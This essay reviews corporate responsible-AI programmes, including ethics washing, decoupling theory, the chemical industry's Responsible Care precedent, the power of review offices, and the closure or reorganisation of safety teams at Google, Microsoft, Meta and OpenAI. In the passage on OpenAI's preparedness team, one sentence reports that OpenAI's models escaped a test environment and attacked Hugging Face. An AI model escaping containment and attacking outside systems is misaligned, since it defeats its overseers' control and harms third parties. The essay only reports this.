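Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave reasons to doubt that engineers will follow principles their company adopted for the sake of its reputation. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, and many had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics. But medicine has several things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas technology companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders. Doctors can also draw on centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, and on tested ways of applying principles to cases, such as ethics committees. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association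 can go on working. Mittelstadt therefore argued that an AI developer gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable obligations, and can gain in reputation immediately.

He also cited a meta-analysis, a statistical study that pools earlier ones, which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The meta-analysis supports the critics' view of the bare principles that companies published around 2018, but it also supports the view that required reviews and regular habits can succeed where principles fail.

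Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, was harsher. He called AI principles meaningless, because a company can define a word like "fairness" to fit a product it has already planned. He called them isolated, because the industry and the degree courses that supply its engineers largely ignore ethics. He called them toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. Google's short-lived external advisory council, for instance, had no power to veto a project. Munn's most distinctive claim is that principles do harm by using up money and expertise that could go to better work. He gives no figures, and his argument holds only if companies would otherwise have spent the money well.

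Munn's own proposals weaken his case against whole programmes. He recommends datasheets, model cards and audits during development, and Microsoft's programme draws on the first two. A vague principle also does less damage when specific rules accompany it. Munn's criticism is therefore much stronger against lists of principles than against programmes that have turned those principles into tasks.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of them "ethics owners", or staff whose jobs made them responsible for ethics. Three beliefs common in the industry shaped the ethics owners' work: that the most talented people are best placed to solve any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. They therefore favoured tools that engineers would accept, such as checklists,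 training modules and software for measuring bias. One research leader said that if a procedure is a roadblock without value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Metcalf and colleagues also feared that procedures could make matters worse. They drew on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and gradually came to treat signs of danger as normal. An ethics review might have the same effect if a completed form makes a known problem look acceptable. Metcalf and colleagues give no example of this happening at an AI company.

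Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Other companies then copy the public gestures and learn little from the decisions to hold products back. But this silence would also hide some of the programmes' real successes from outsiders. Metcalf and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether the ethics owners would succeed.

### Decoupling

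In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation can benefit from a structure that changes nothing. They focused on organisations such as schools, whose work outsiders find hard to judge. A school with certified teachers and a standard curriculum looks proper, so parents trust it and governments fund it, even if nobody has checked how much the pupils learn. Organisations therefore adopt the structures that people around them regard as proper, and gain legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival.

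These structures may not suit the daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often deal with this conflict by decoupling, or separating their formal policies from their daily practice. Managers keep goals vague, avoid close inspection and leave difficult matters to professionals whose judgement others take on trust. They also count activities instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treated rather than those it cured. A company does something similar when it reports how many AI products it reviewed but not how many the reviews stopped. Microsoft's report fits this pattern, although an honest company might publish the same figures if it found the effects of its reviews hard to count.

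The sincerity of ethics staff doesn't disprove decoupling, because good intentions don't ensure that their advice affects the product. Sincere staff may even make decoupling more effective, since an outsider who meets capable, committed specialists will reasonably trust the company more, whether or not anybody acts on their recommendations. Metcalf and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that people inside these companies wanted to do good work. Ito likewise believed that one of the Partnership's founders had wanted much more than whitewashing, and attributed the disappointing result to "the trajectory that these things take". Better evidence against decoupling would be a case in which specialists changed a product that its team wanted to ship as it was.

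Decoupling need not be permanent, as the late rise of Germany's data protection officers suggests. A company that appoints staff mainly for appearances may later need them, and by then those staff will know where the problems are.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides a well-studied precedent. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies everywhere faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the American programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalties for members who failed to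 meet its requirements.

In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required plants to report their toxic releases, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members without relying on the industry association's account. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions.

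However, firms chose whether to join, and those with the worst records may have had the most to gain, so the slower progress might reflect the kind of firm that joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study, using data up to 2001. They still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted releases by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds.

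These results are compatible. An explosion injures the company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and gets into the news, whereas routine releases mostly affect neighbours, who may never connect an illness with the plant. If that explains the difference, the same programme changed conduct where failure was visible and expensive for the company, but not where the harm fell on other people. The studies did not test this explanation directly, but it matches the contrast between software security and unfair hiring tools.

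From the mid-2000s the American association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, which made it harder to join and do nothing. The certificate still covers how a company manages its risks and sets no limit on how much pollution it releases, so members remain committed to a process rather than an outcome. The pollution findings cover the years before this change, so they do not show how the certified programme performed.

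Researchers cannot yet run King and Lenox's test on Microsoft or Google. The test relied on a public record of toxic releases from every large plant, and nobody has a comparable record of the harm done by each company's AI products.

### The argument, premise by premise

The critics' case can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot easily see how a company builds AI, so they judge it largely by its principles, offices and reports.
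2. These visible things cost a company less than changing or cancelling products.
3. When products fall short of the principles, outsiders seldom notice or impose a penalty.
4. Companies spend money where they expect a return.
5. Companies will therefore build the visible parts of a programme, and will change products mainly where they had other reasons to do so.

The premise about visibility is the most secure, since even Microsoft's detailed reports do not show how often its reviewers refuse a product.

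The premise that these programmes cost little is clearly true of a page of principles. It is less obviously true of a programme as large as Microsoft's, which has to pay reviewers and can delay launches. A company that wanted only good publicity could probably get it for less. A critic can reply that this spending is still small compared with the revenue a company would lose by cancelling a product, and that a more expensive programme impresses people more.

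Outsiders notice and punish some failures much more often than others. They did so after the computer worms of 2001 and, once breach laws existed, after leaks of personal data. In such cases, the critics' own reasoning predicts that a programme will change conduct. Critics and supporters can therefore agree that companies respond to harm that outsiders notice and punish, while disagreeing about how much of the harm from AI is of that kind.

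The premise about returns leaves out disagreements within a company. A reviewer may care about a harm that the sales team would prefer to ignore, and may sometimes win the argument. Microsoft's refusal to support facial recognition at traffic stops seems to be an example, although Microsoft chose to publicise it.

Even if every premise is true, the programmes can still bring real improvements. A company has little reason to resist a cheap one, such as a more sensitive filter in an image generator. The argument mainly predicts that companies will rarely refuse to do something when refusing is expensive, and that they will weaken their commitments when keeping them becomes costly. Evidence that a company built its programme to protect its reputation does not show that either prediction is correct.

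### Ethics bashing

Accusing companies of ethics washing can become a way to avoid an argument. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that technology companies were using the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and weak law. But she thought some critics had responded with "ethics bashing", in which they equated ethics with corporate boards and self-governance schemes and so came to treat moral philosophy as trivial.

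Dismissing every ethical claim in technology policy as decoration is a mistake, partly because the critics need moral arguments themselves. Someone who says it is unjust to jail a person because of a risk score, however accurate the score, is making a moral argument, and so was Metzinger when he proposed red lines. Without such arguments, critics have no basis for saying what is wrong with the companies' conduct.

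The accusation can also become impossible to answer. A company can look manipulative for publishing principles and indifferent if it doesn't. If the definition is based on motive, almost nothing the company does can disprove the charge, because even good conduct might be for show. A definition based on behaviour at least lets a company show that its products changed.

Bietti's reply defends moral reasoning, but a company cannot use that defence to show that its review office works. The reply also applies to only some of the critics. Wagner and Mittelstadt both wanted more demanding ethics, backed by outside oversight or law. Munn's title is closer to ethics bashing than his proposals are, since they appeal to justice throughout.

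### Promises that others can use

Employees and outside critics can use promises that a company published to improve its reputation. An employee who objects to a project can point to the company's own principles, which managers cannot easily dismiss as personal politics. Critics can show what a company has changed. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, reporters could say exactly what the company had removed. Zvi Mowshowitz could likewise compare Anthropic's new safety policy with the commitments in the old one. In the United States, a company that breaks a promise to consumers also risks a charge of deception from the Federal Trade Commission, which is how voluntary privacy policies acquired some legal force.

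Employees who try to hold a company to its promises can put themselves at risk. Mittelstadt saw some hope in the protests by Google's employees, but he noted that companies' incentives discourage whistleblowing and that people who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. He added that a company's reputation is threatened only as long as the public remembers the issue.

A promise never to build a certain thing is much easier for critics to use against a company than a vague promise of fairness or a promise to hold a review. This may be why industry members of the European expert group worked so hard to remove the red lines from its guidelines. The guidelines were not binding, so the members would have had little reason to object if such promises were only for show.

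## The case that it depends on the power of the people who run them

Responsible AI reviews have changed some products but not others, so supporters and critics both have examples to cite. A third group of writers explains the difference by who holds power inside the company. They argue that a responsible AI office, which writes the internal rules and reviews or advises product teams, matters only if it can get those teams to do things they would not otherwise do. If it can't, the company still has its principles, forms and annual report, but its products stay much as they were, however sincere the staff.

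### When an office has power

Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, who study technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this view in a 2025 article. They wanted to help outsiders judge whether a company's office is "merely symbolic", meaning that it publicly claims to promote ethical values but doesn't. They argued that an office is merely symbolic if and only if it lacks power.

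Their account of power comes from a theory that the organisation researcher David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. Departments depend on one another, and a department gains power by controlling something the others need, whatever its formal rank. The sociologist Michel Crozier had described an example in French tobacco factories, where almost everything followed fixed rules except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and production stopped until they did, so they had much more influence than their position suggested.

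Biddle and colleagues set three conditions for an AI office, and the maintenance workers would have met all of them. One is that the office must help the company cope with uncertainty. For example, a company that wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants doesn't know how employers will use it, whom it will harm or how regulators will react. An office helps the company cope with this uncertainty if its judgement affects whether and how the company releases the tool.

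The office must also be hard to replace. Its staff need to understand ethics, know enough about AI to see which technical choices matter, and get on with engineers who care about speed. If the legal department or a consultant could do the same work, the office has less power.

Finally, the office must be central, meaning that its work connects with that of many other units and that the company's main business would quickly suffer if the office stopped working. Biddle and colleagues thought an office could become central by acting as an independent watchdog, placing ethicists in development teams, or running compulsory training. Training seems the weakest of these options because, although it reaches everyone, a company could cancel it and still ship its products on time.

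An office has some power if it meets all three conditions to some degree, and more power the better it meets them.

### Where the power comes from

A company without a responsible AI office will suffer commercially only if somebody penalises it. Biddle and colleagues named three groups that could. Customers and campaigners can boycott the company or organise protests, and buyers might come to prefer products with an ethical certificate. Governments can impose duties that require specialists, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Influential insiders, such as senior managers, large investors or engineers who are hard to replace, can threaten to withdraw their money or labour.

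None of these groups can easily keep up the pressure. Campaigners run short of money, and consumers can't see how a company builds its models. Politicians may depend on technology firms for campaign funds. Executives who want to develop AI responsibly also want to make money from it.

The third view is therefore not fully independent of the other two. If an office gets its power largely from outside pressure, its effect also depends on who is watching the company. Germany's data protection officers, for example, owed much of their authority to such pressure.

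The condition of centrality also has a problem. A rule that no product may ship without the office's approval immediately makes the office central, but the managers who wrote the rule can repeal it. A better test is to ask what would happen if the company dropped both the office and the rule. The office's position is fairly secure if customers would leave or a regulator would impose a fine, but it depends on management's goodwill if the only effect would be faster launches.

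### Questions an outsider can ask

Biddle and colleagues turned their account into three groups of questions for journalists, auditors, regulators and researchers.

One group of questions is meant to establish whether the company has a genuine office. An investigator would ask which values the office promotes and whether it has adapted them to the company's products. The investigator would also ask whether the office issues specific requirements to development teams, how it justifies them, whether other units can interfere with its work, and whether employees can report problems in confidence.

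Another group of questions concerns the office's power: whether any projects need its approval, whether it can refuse approval or demand substantial changes, and whether it has ever done so. An investigator would also want to know whether other units obey the office and what harm the company would suffer without it.

The remaining questions are about the office's capacity to monitor and intervene, and other people's capacity to monitor the office. They cover its budget, its size compared with the company's research and development, its members' qualifications, who assesses its performance, who can dismiss its members, and whether current and former employees may criticise the company in public.

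Biddle and colleagues argued that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it sends back marketing material, or nothing, outsiders have a reason to suspect ethics washing. They accepted that other evidence could outweigh this reason, such as evidence that the company was protecting a customer's secrets or being sued. Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and trust a company because its communications department describes its committees impressively. Questions about refusals are harder to answer this way, because a convincing reply needs actual cases.

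### Powerful offices that still permit ethics washing

Biddle and colleagues described three kinds of office that have power but still leave a company open to the charge of ethics washing.

An under-resourced office does what it promises but can't cover a large company. It might check early research projects well but never see the finished products, or make systems easier to explain while neglecting fairness. A selectively committed office enforces its rules except when doing so is inconvenient, so a team facing an important deadline may release a system without review. The people involved may believe the system is safe. A co-opted office helps hide wrongdoing. It might make sure researchers get consent from the people they study, while using its influence to cover up misconduct that would cost the company money.

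The co-opted office is a difficulty for the underlying theory. In Hickson's account, a department gains power by solving problems that matter to the organisation. For a technology company, these include lawsuits, hostile news stories and new regulation. A responsible AI office can therefore become powerful by protecting the company well, which is what critics say these offices are for. Sometimes the best way to protect the company is to improve the product. But an office gains little influence by raising a harm that is unlikely ever to come to light.

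### Google's council and Microsoft's review office

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's developers could ignore their recommendations. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The company said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

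The council clearly fails the test. It had no part in any team's work, and its closure delayed no products. The employees who opposed it did much better. They had no official role in the matter, but Google needed them, and within days they got the company to abandon a plan it had just announced. They are a good example of the influential insiders Biddle and colleagues describe.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI appears to have more power. Required reviews connect its work with that of many product teams, and its staff help the company cope with uncertainty about new laws. It is less clear whether Microsoft could replace them, because its lawyers, internal advisory committee and champions in product groups could take over parts of the work. Microsoft's refusal to support facial recognition at traffic stops is evidence that reviewers have used their authority against a customer's wishes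 at least once.

The public evidence is therefore enough to doubt that Microsoft's programme is merely symbolic, but it doesn't rule out an under-resourced or selectively committed office. Outsiders don't know how many refusals there have been, how often a senior manager obtains an exception, or whether teams keep to the conditions after approval. They also can't compare the Office's budget with what Microsoft spends on the products it reviews. Microsoft could publish most of this information without revealing a customer's name.

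### What the staff say about their own power

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Four were with people who worked on machine learning without specialising in ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. The sample may therefore lean towards people who felt free to complain, though the agreements could equally have kept out the worst stories.

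The staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a product. As in the interviews by Wang and colleagues, product teams often asked for help too late, in some cases after they had trained the model.

Companies also guided their decisions by a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and judged employees by them. An intern at a company that depended on users' engagement had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw anyone produce such proof. In effect, this put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to reduce engagement. When staff offered engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had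 to reach, and often there was none in the law or the research.

Frequent reorganisations weakened the staff further. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations hurt an office that works by persuasion more than one with formal authority, because each one can break up the friendships its influence depends on.

One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one telling teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they resented it. Ali and colleagues found that such risks fell especially on people from marginalised groups, who often felt obliged to speak up. The need for personal courage is a sign that an office is weak. A team will blame the reviewer who objects to a launch unless a rule requires the reviewer's approval, in which case the team can blame the rule.

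Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can hardly be central to the work of managers who don't know it exists. A director the researchers interviewed said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up there. Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

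A small minority of interviewees described a procedure closer to Microsoft's, with a compulsory impact assessment at the start and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked it, and one said it caught things that would otherwise have been missed. Their accounts fit the view that formal authority makes a difference.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had well-developed programmes, and staff there could require essential changes before a release and put off less urgent ones. But across the sample, interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with anyone's plans, whereas fixing it may delay the product or remove a feature. One engineer's team had built a fairness measure into the company's system for testing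 product changes. "Getting it included is one thing", the engineer said, and "having people take action on it is another".

Formal procedures did not guarantee authority either. A scientist at a company with clear guidelines and a defined release process recalled that, before a major launch, the team was told it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". On another generative AI product, the ethics team's main aim was to block some kinds of sensitive input and output. The product team refused because it regarded the feature as a selling point, but the ethics team had enough power to get stricter limits elsewhere.

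Ahlawat and colleagues' term "minimum viable ethics" comes from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Legal reasons were the most effective ones staff could give for a change. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can override any amount of disagreement from executives. During elections or public unrest, teams briefly got more control over products, and a tool that one engineer built for such a period grew into a lasting project. A manager working on fairness said that when there was no legal risk and the work would significantly harm the product, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

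These findings are good evidence for the third view, and show how quickly power can change. The same people in the same office could do more in an election month than in an ordinary one. Outside pressure also influenced what they worked on. Some teams that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users turned towards legal compliance, and one interviewee felt that they were now serving the business and not the people who would use the products. One would expect this shift if offices gain power by solving the company's problems.

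Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, however, did not want a veto. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. Persuasion also sometimes worked. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Biddle and colleagues' definition would still class an office that improves products this way as symbolic if the company could close it without trouble, though they conceded that a powerless office might do some good.

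Both studies rely on what staff remembered and were willing to say, and neither compared products from companies with strong and weak offices. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to admitted that they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions.

### Dismissals, closures and moves

If removing a powerful office would quickly disrupt a company, then a company's carrying on as before after closing its responsible AI office is some evidence that the office was weak. Several companies have closed such offices, so this inference can be tried on them.

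The best-known case is Google's break with Timnit Gebru in December 2020. She co-led a research team on AI ethics and had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and tendency to repeat prejudice. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached the internal reviewers too late. More than a thousand Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company.

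Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as proof of the risks they ran. The case is weaker evidence about Google's product reviews, because she led a research group that did not approve launches. But it shows that a well-known expert with a lot of support among employees could not protect her own position, and it may have discouraged others from raising concerns, though that effect is hard to measure.

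In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, a vice president told the team that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott is also one of the two leaders of Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, so he both gave the programme authority and put pressure on it. Microsoft responded that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which remained open.

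The closed team had helped designers apply the Office's rules. It had also warned that an image generator for the Bing search engine could damage artists' livelihoods, and suggested measures such as blocking the names of living artists. Platformer reported that Microsoft released a test version without any of these measures. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. If Platformer's account is right, the team had little power over this product even before it closed.

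Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company. Outsiders could not see whether the transferred staff kept their old duties or became ordinary product developers.

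In August 2026, news reports said Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) said the move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September and would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. The team tests models for risks such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff feared losing independence and access to developers, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised concerns about the team's ability to detect threats.

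*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, includes Google's reply. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said that its remit would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important. Google said it was bringing safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

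Two years earlier, Google had given nearly the opposite reason for moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported that the move was meant to let them "be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two moves may not have involved the same people, and distance from developers can make a reviewer more independent. But a unit responsible for lobbying has its own interest in how dangerous the company's models appear to governments. A team in that unit could gain influence over public policy and still find it harder to get developers to take an awkward result seriously.

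It is unclear whether OpenAI closed its preparedness team or reorganised it. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

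A spokesperson then told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment before publication. She also observed that both sides accepted that the work was divided by subject, but disagreed about whether the people doing it were still a team. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, though an executive who receives separate reports may miss connections that a team working together would notice.

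### Closing a team or spreading its work

All these companies said the work would continue, which may well be true. People who want responsible AI to become a normal part of engineering have reason to welcome some of these moves. If ordinary developers learn to test for unfairness, a company may need fewer central specialists. Specialists who sit with developers can also intervene earlier. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff placed inside product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming plans. However, when Microsoft spread security work among its programmers in the 2000s, it kept a central team that reviewed the results.

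There is another flaw in inferring that an office was weak because it was easy to close. The office may still have changed what the company built. Suppose it regularly stopped the company from releasing products that would harm people outside the company. Closing it would let the company release more products, sooner, and the harm might take years to appear or never be traced to the company, so managers would see no disruption. The easy closure would show that the office was weak only in the sense that it couldn't make its own removal difficult for the company. Conversely, an office that changes little may survive for years because it costs little to run and helps the company's reputation.

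To find out whether a company has spread the work or ended it, an investigator would have to compare the same things before and after the change.

| What to compare | Signs that the work moved into product teams | Signs that the work ended |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Named employees do it as part of their paid jobs | Staff leave, or volunteers try to keep it going |
| Authority | Somebody outside the product's management can still delay a release | Former reviewers can only advise |
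| Timing | Specialists see a product during design | Specialists see it just before launch, or afterwards |
| Careers | Managers count the work when they decide promotions | Promotions depend only on features, users and revenue |
| Overview | Somebody still compares risks across products | Each team knows only about its own product |
| Results | Teams release no more products with known, unresolved problems than before | Such releases become more common, or nobody counts them |

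Responsible AI work can fall to volunteers, as in the table. One person whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had informally volunteered to do some of it after the company laid off a senior specialist.

The companies' public replies mostly concern staff and reporting lines. Google promised to preserve headcount and access, Meta said where its people had gone, and OpenAI named the executive in charge. These facts are relevant, but a company can keep every employee and still take away their power to delay a release, so evidence about authority and results would be more informative. Ahlawat and colleagues suggested tracking how often a company approves a product update that exceeds its limit on a bias measure, which a company could do fairly easily. If that number rose sharply in the year after a reorganisation, the claim that the work had merely moved would be hard to believe.

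## Do developers work differently?

Supporters expect developers to form new habits, critics expect them to fill in the forms and carry on as before, and the third group expects either result, depending on how much power the responsible AI office has. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of people who build AI, and have occasionally watched them work. The results show fairly clearly that more developers have heard of responsible AI and that more of the work follows a set procedure. There is much less evidence on whether developers build different products.

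### How to observe a developer culture

A developer working on a tool that ranks job applicants may be aware that such tools can be unfair to women. She may also know how to test for this, and understand why a small absolute gap can hide a large relative one. She may give the problem priority, meaning that she would accept a later launch to fix it. None of this guarantees her conduct, which is whether she actually fixes the problem.

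*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between awareness, knowledge and attitudes, meaning how much people value responsible AI against competing aims such as speed to market. Conduct can change without any of these changing. If the release system rejects any product that lacks a fairness test, an engineer will run the test whatever she thinks of fairness. People affected by the product may still benefit, but the culture has changed only if she would keep running the test after the company dropped the rule.

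Culture is therefore harder to observe than compliance, but a researcher with access to a company's records could look for signs of it.

| Part of developer culture | What a researcher could record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do unprompted | Problems they log before a form or reviewer asks, and tests they run on projects that need no review | Completed forms and training attendance |
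| What the company rewards | Promotions of people who delayed a launch to fix a harm, compared with similar colleagues | A line about responsibility in job descriptions |
| Which concerns people can safely raise | Who objects in meetings, and how their next performance review goes | The number of complaints, since a low number may mean few problems or frightened staff |

The researcher should record decisions as well as conversations about ethics, because developers regard some ethical choices as technical. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for use against human trafficking. A developer might decide which features of an online escort advertisement count as signs of trafficking. The same features appear in advertisements by sex workers who have not been trafficked, so the choice affects who comes under suspicion.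 Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people often had real ethical commitments, but their profession and institution influenced which problems they recognised as ethical.

### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues reviewed the research on how people in industry practise responsible AI. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from people in industry, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. They read the resulting 161 papers, published between 2019 and August 2025, without help from generative AI.

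In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until the researchers asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, people without formal responsibility for these issues could usually explain why they mattered and often knew about their company's rules. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked developers to rank their concerns, probably because privacy laws already applied to them.

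Procedures changed too. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or reacting to a public incident, and some discovered biases "by happenstance". From 2023, researchers found more companies with their own testing procedures. Some teams looked for bias in the training data while they were still deciding what problem the system should solve. One group of researchers described fairness testing as "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools.

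Documentation changed in a similar way. Early studies found that teams often kept no record of how they had chosen their data or measures, which made results hard to explain to colleagues. In recent studies, designated staff more often did this work, and some companies kept databases of failures that users had reported. Several studies found that employers had begun to judge some staff partly on the quality of their documentation. This is notable because rewards looked like the weakest step in turning a duty into a habit.

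Supporters would hope to see these changes, but the review can't show how common they are. Deng and colleagues cite studies that illustrate the shift, but they don't estimate what share of companies or developers made it. Two-thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later, so there were more chances to find good practice in the later period. The studies also covered different kinds of people. One of the recent studies of fairness testing interviewed fairness specialists, who would naturally have better procedures than the general developers in some earlier research. Companies did hire more specialists over these years, which is a real change, but it could have happened without ordinary developers working any differently.

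Interviewing the same people twice avoids part of this difficulty. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) uses 55 interviews with AI developers from 2020 and 43 from 2023. Deng and colleagues say the second round returned to the same 26 practitioners, which may be compatible with these figures if only 26 people took part both times. According to their summary, developers with and without much experience of AI ethics thought that people in general had come to treat it as more important.

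This is better evidence of a change over time, but not of what caused it. ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds and public debate about AI intensified, so developers might have given the same answers even if their employers had never started a programme. Vaast also mainly studied how hard it is to decide what to do when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, and greater awareness may not help much with that. Two developers who both care about applicants' rights could still disagree about whether to collect data on gender, which would help them detect bias but intrude on privacy.

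### Fairness checklists

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that work on fairness was improvised and depended on individual advocates. A checklist could give those advocates something to cite and make the work more regular, but only if it fitted the team's existing workflow and the company's culture. The researchers warned that teams might otherwise misuse it.

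Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners might adapt a general fairness checklist to their own products (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*). Data scientists and product managers changed its items and built them into the tools they already used. Deng and colleagues see this as a marked change from earlier years, when checklists rarely became part of daily work.

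The comparison is encouraging, but the later study set out to explore adaptation, so it is better evidence that practitioners can adapt a checklist than that many do so without being asked. Adaptation can also strengthen or weaken a checklist. A team working on hiring software might replace a vague question about fairness with a specific test of shortlisting rates, or it might delete the question it expects to fail. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to compare the original and edited checklists, then find out what the team changed in the product.

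### Routine but low priority

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development work. The complaint appears in both the earliest studies and those from 2025. Specialists said that understaffing and deadlines set by product teams left time for only superficial tests. Some said that colleagues avoided the work because other projects had better resources. Start-ups, which often lack a dedicated team and worry about survival, had more trouble than large companies.

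Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked the expertise to do this work well, even when it was their responsibility. In several studies, developers used the tools but misunderstood them. In one, participants tried to remove bias by deleting data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other information. In another, many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In a company's records, both groups would appear to have done fairness work.

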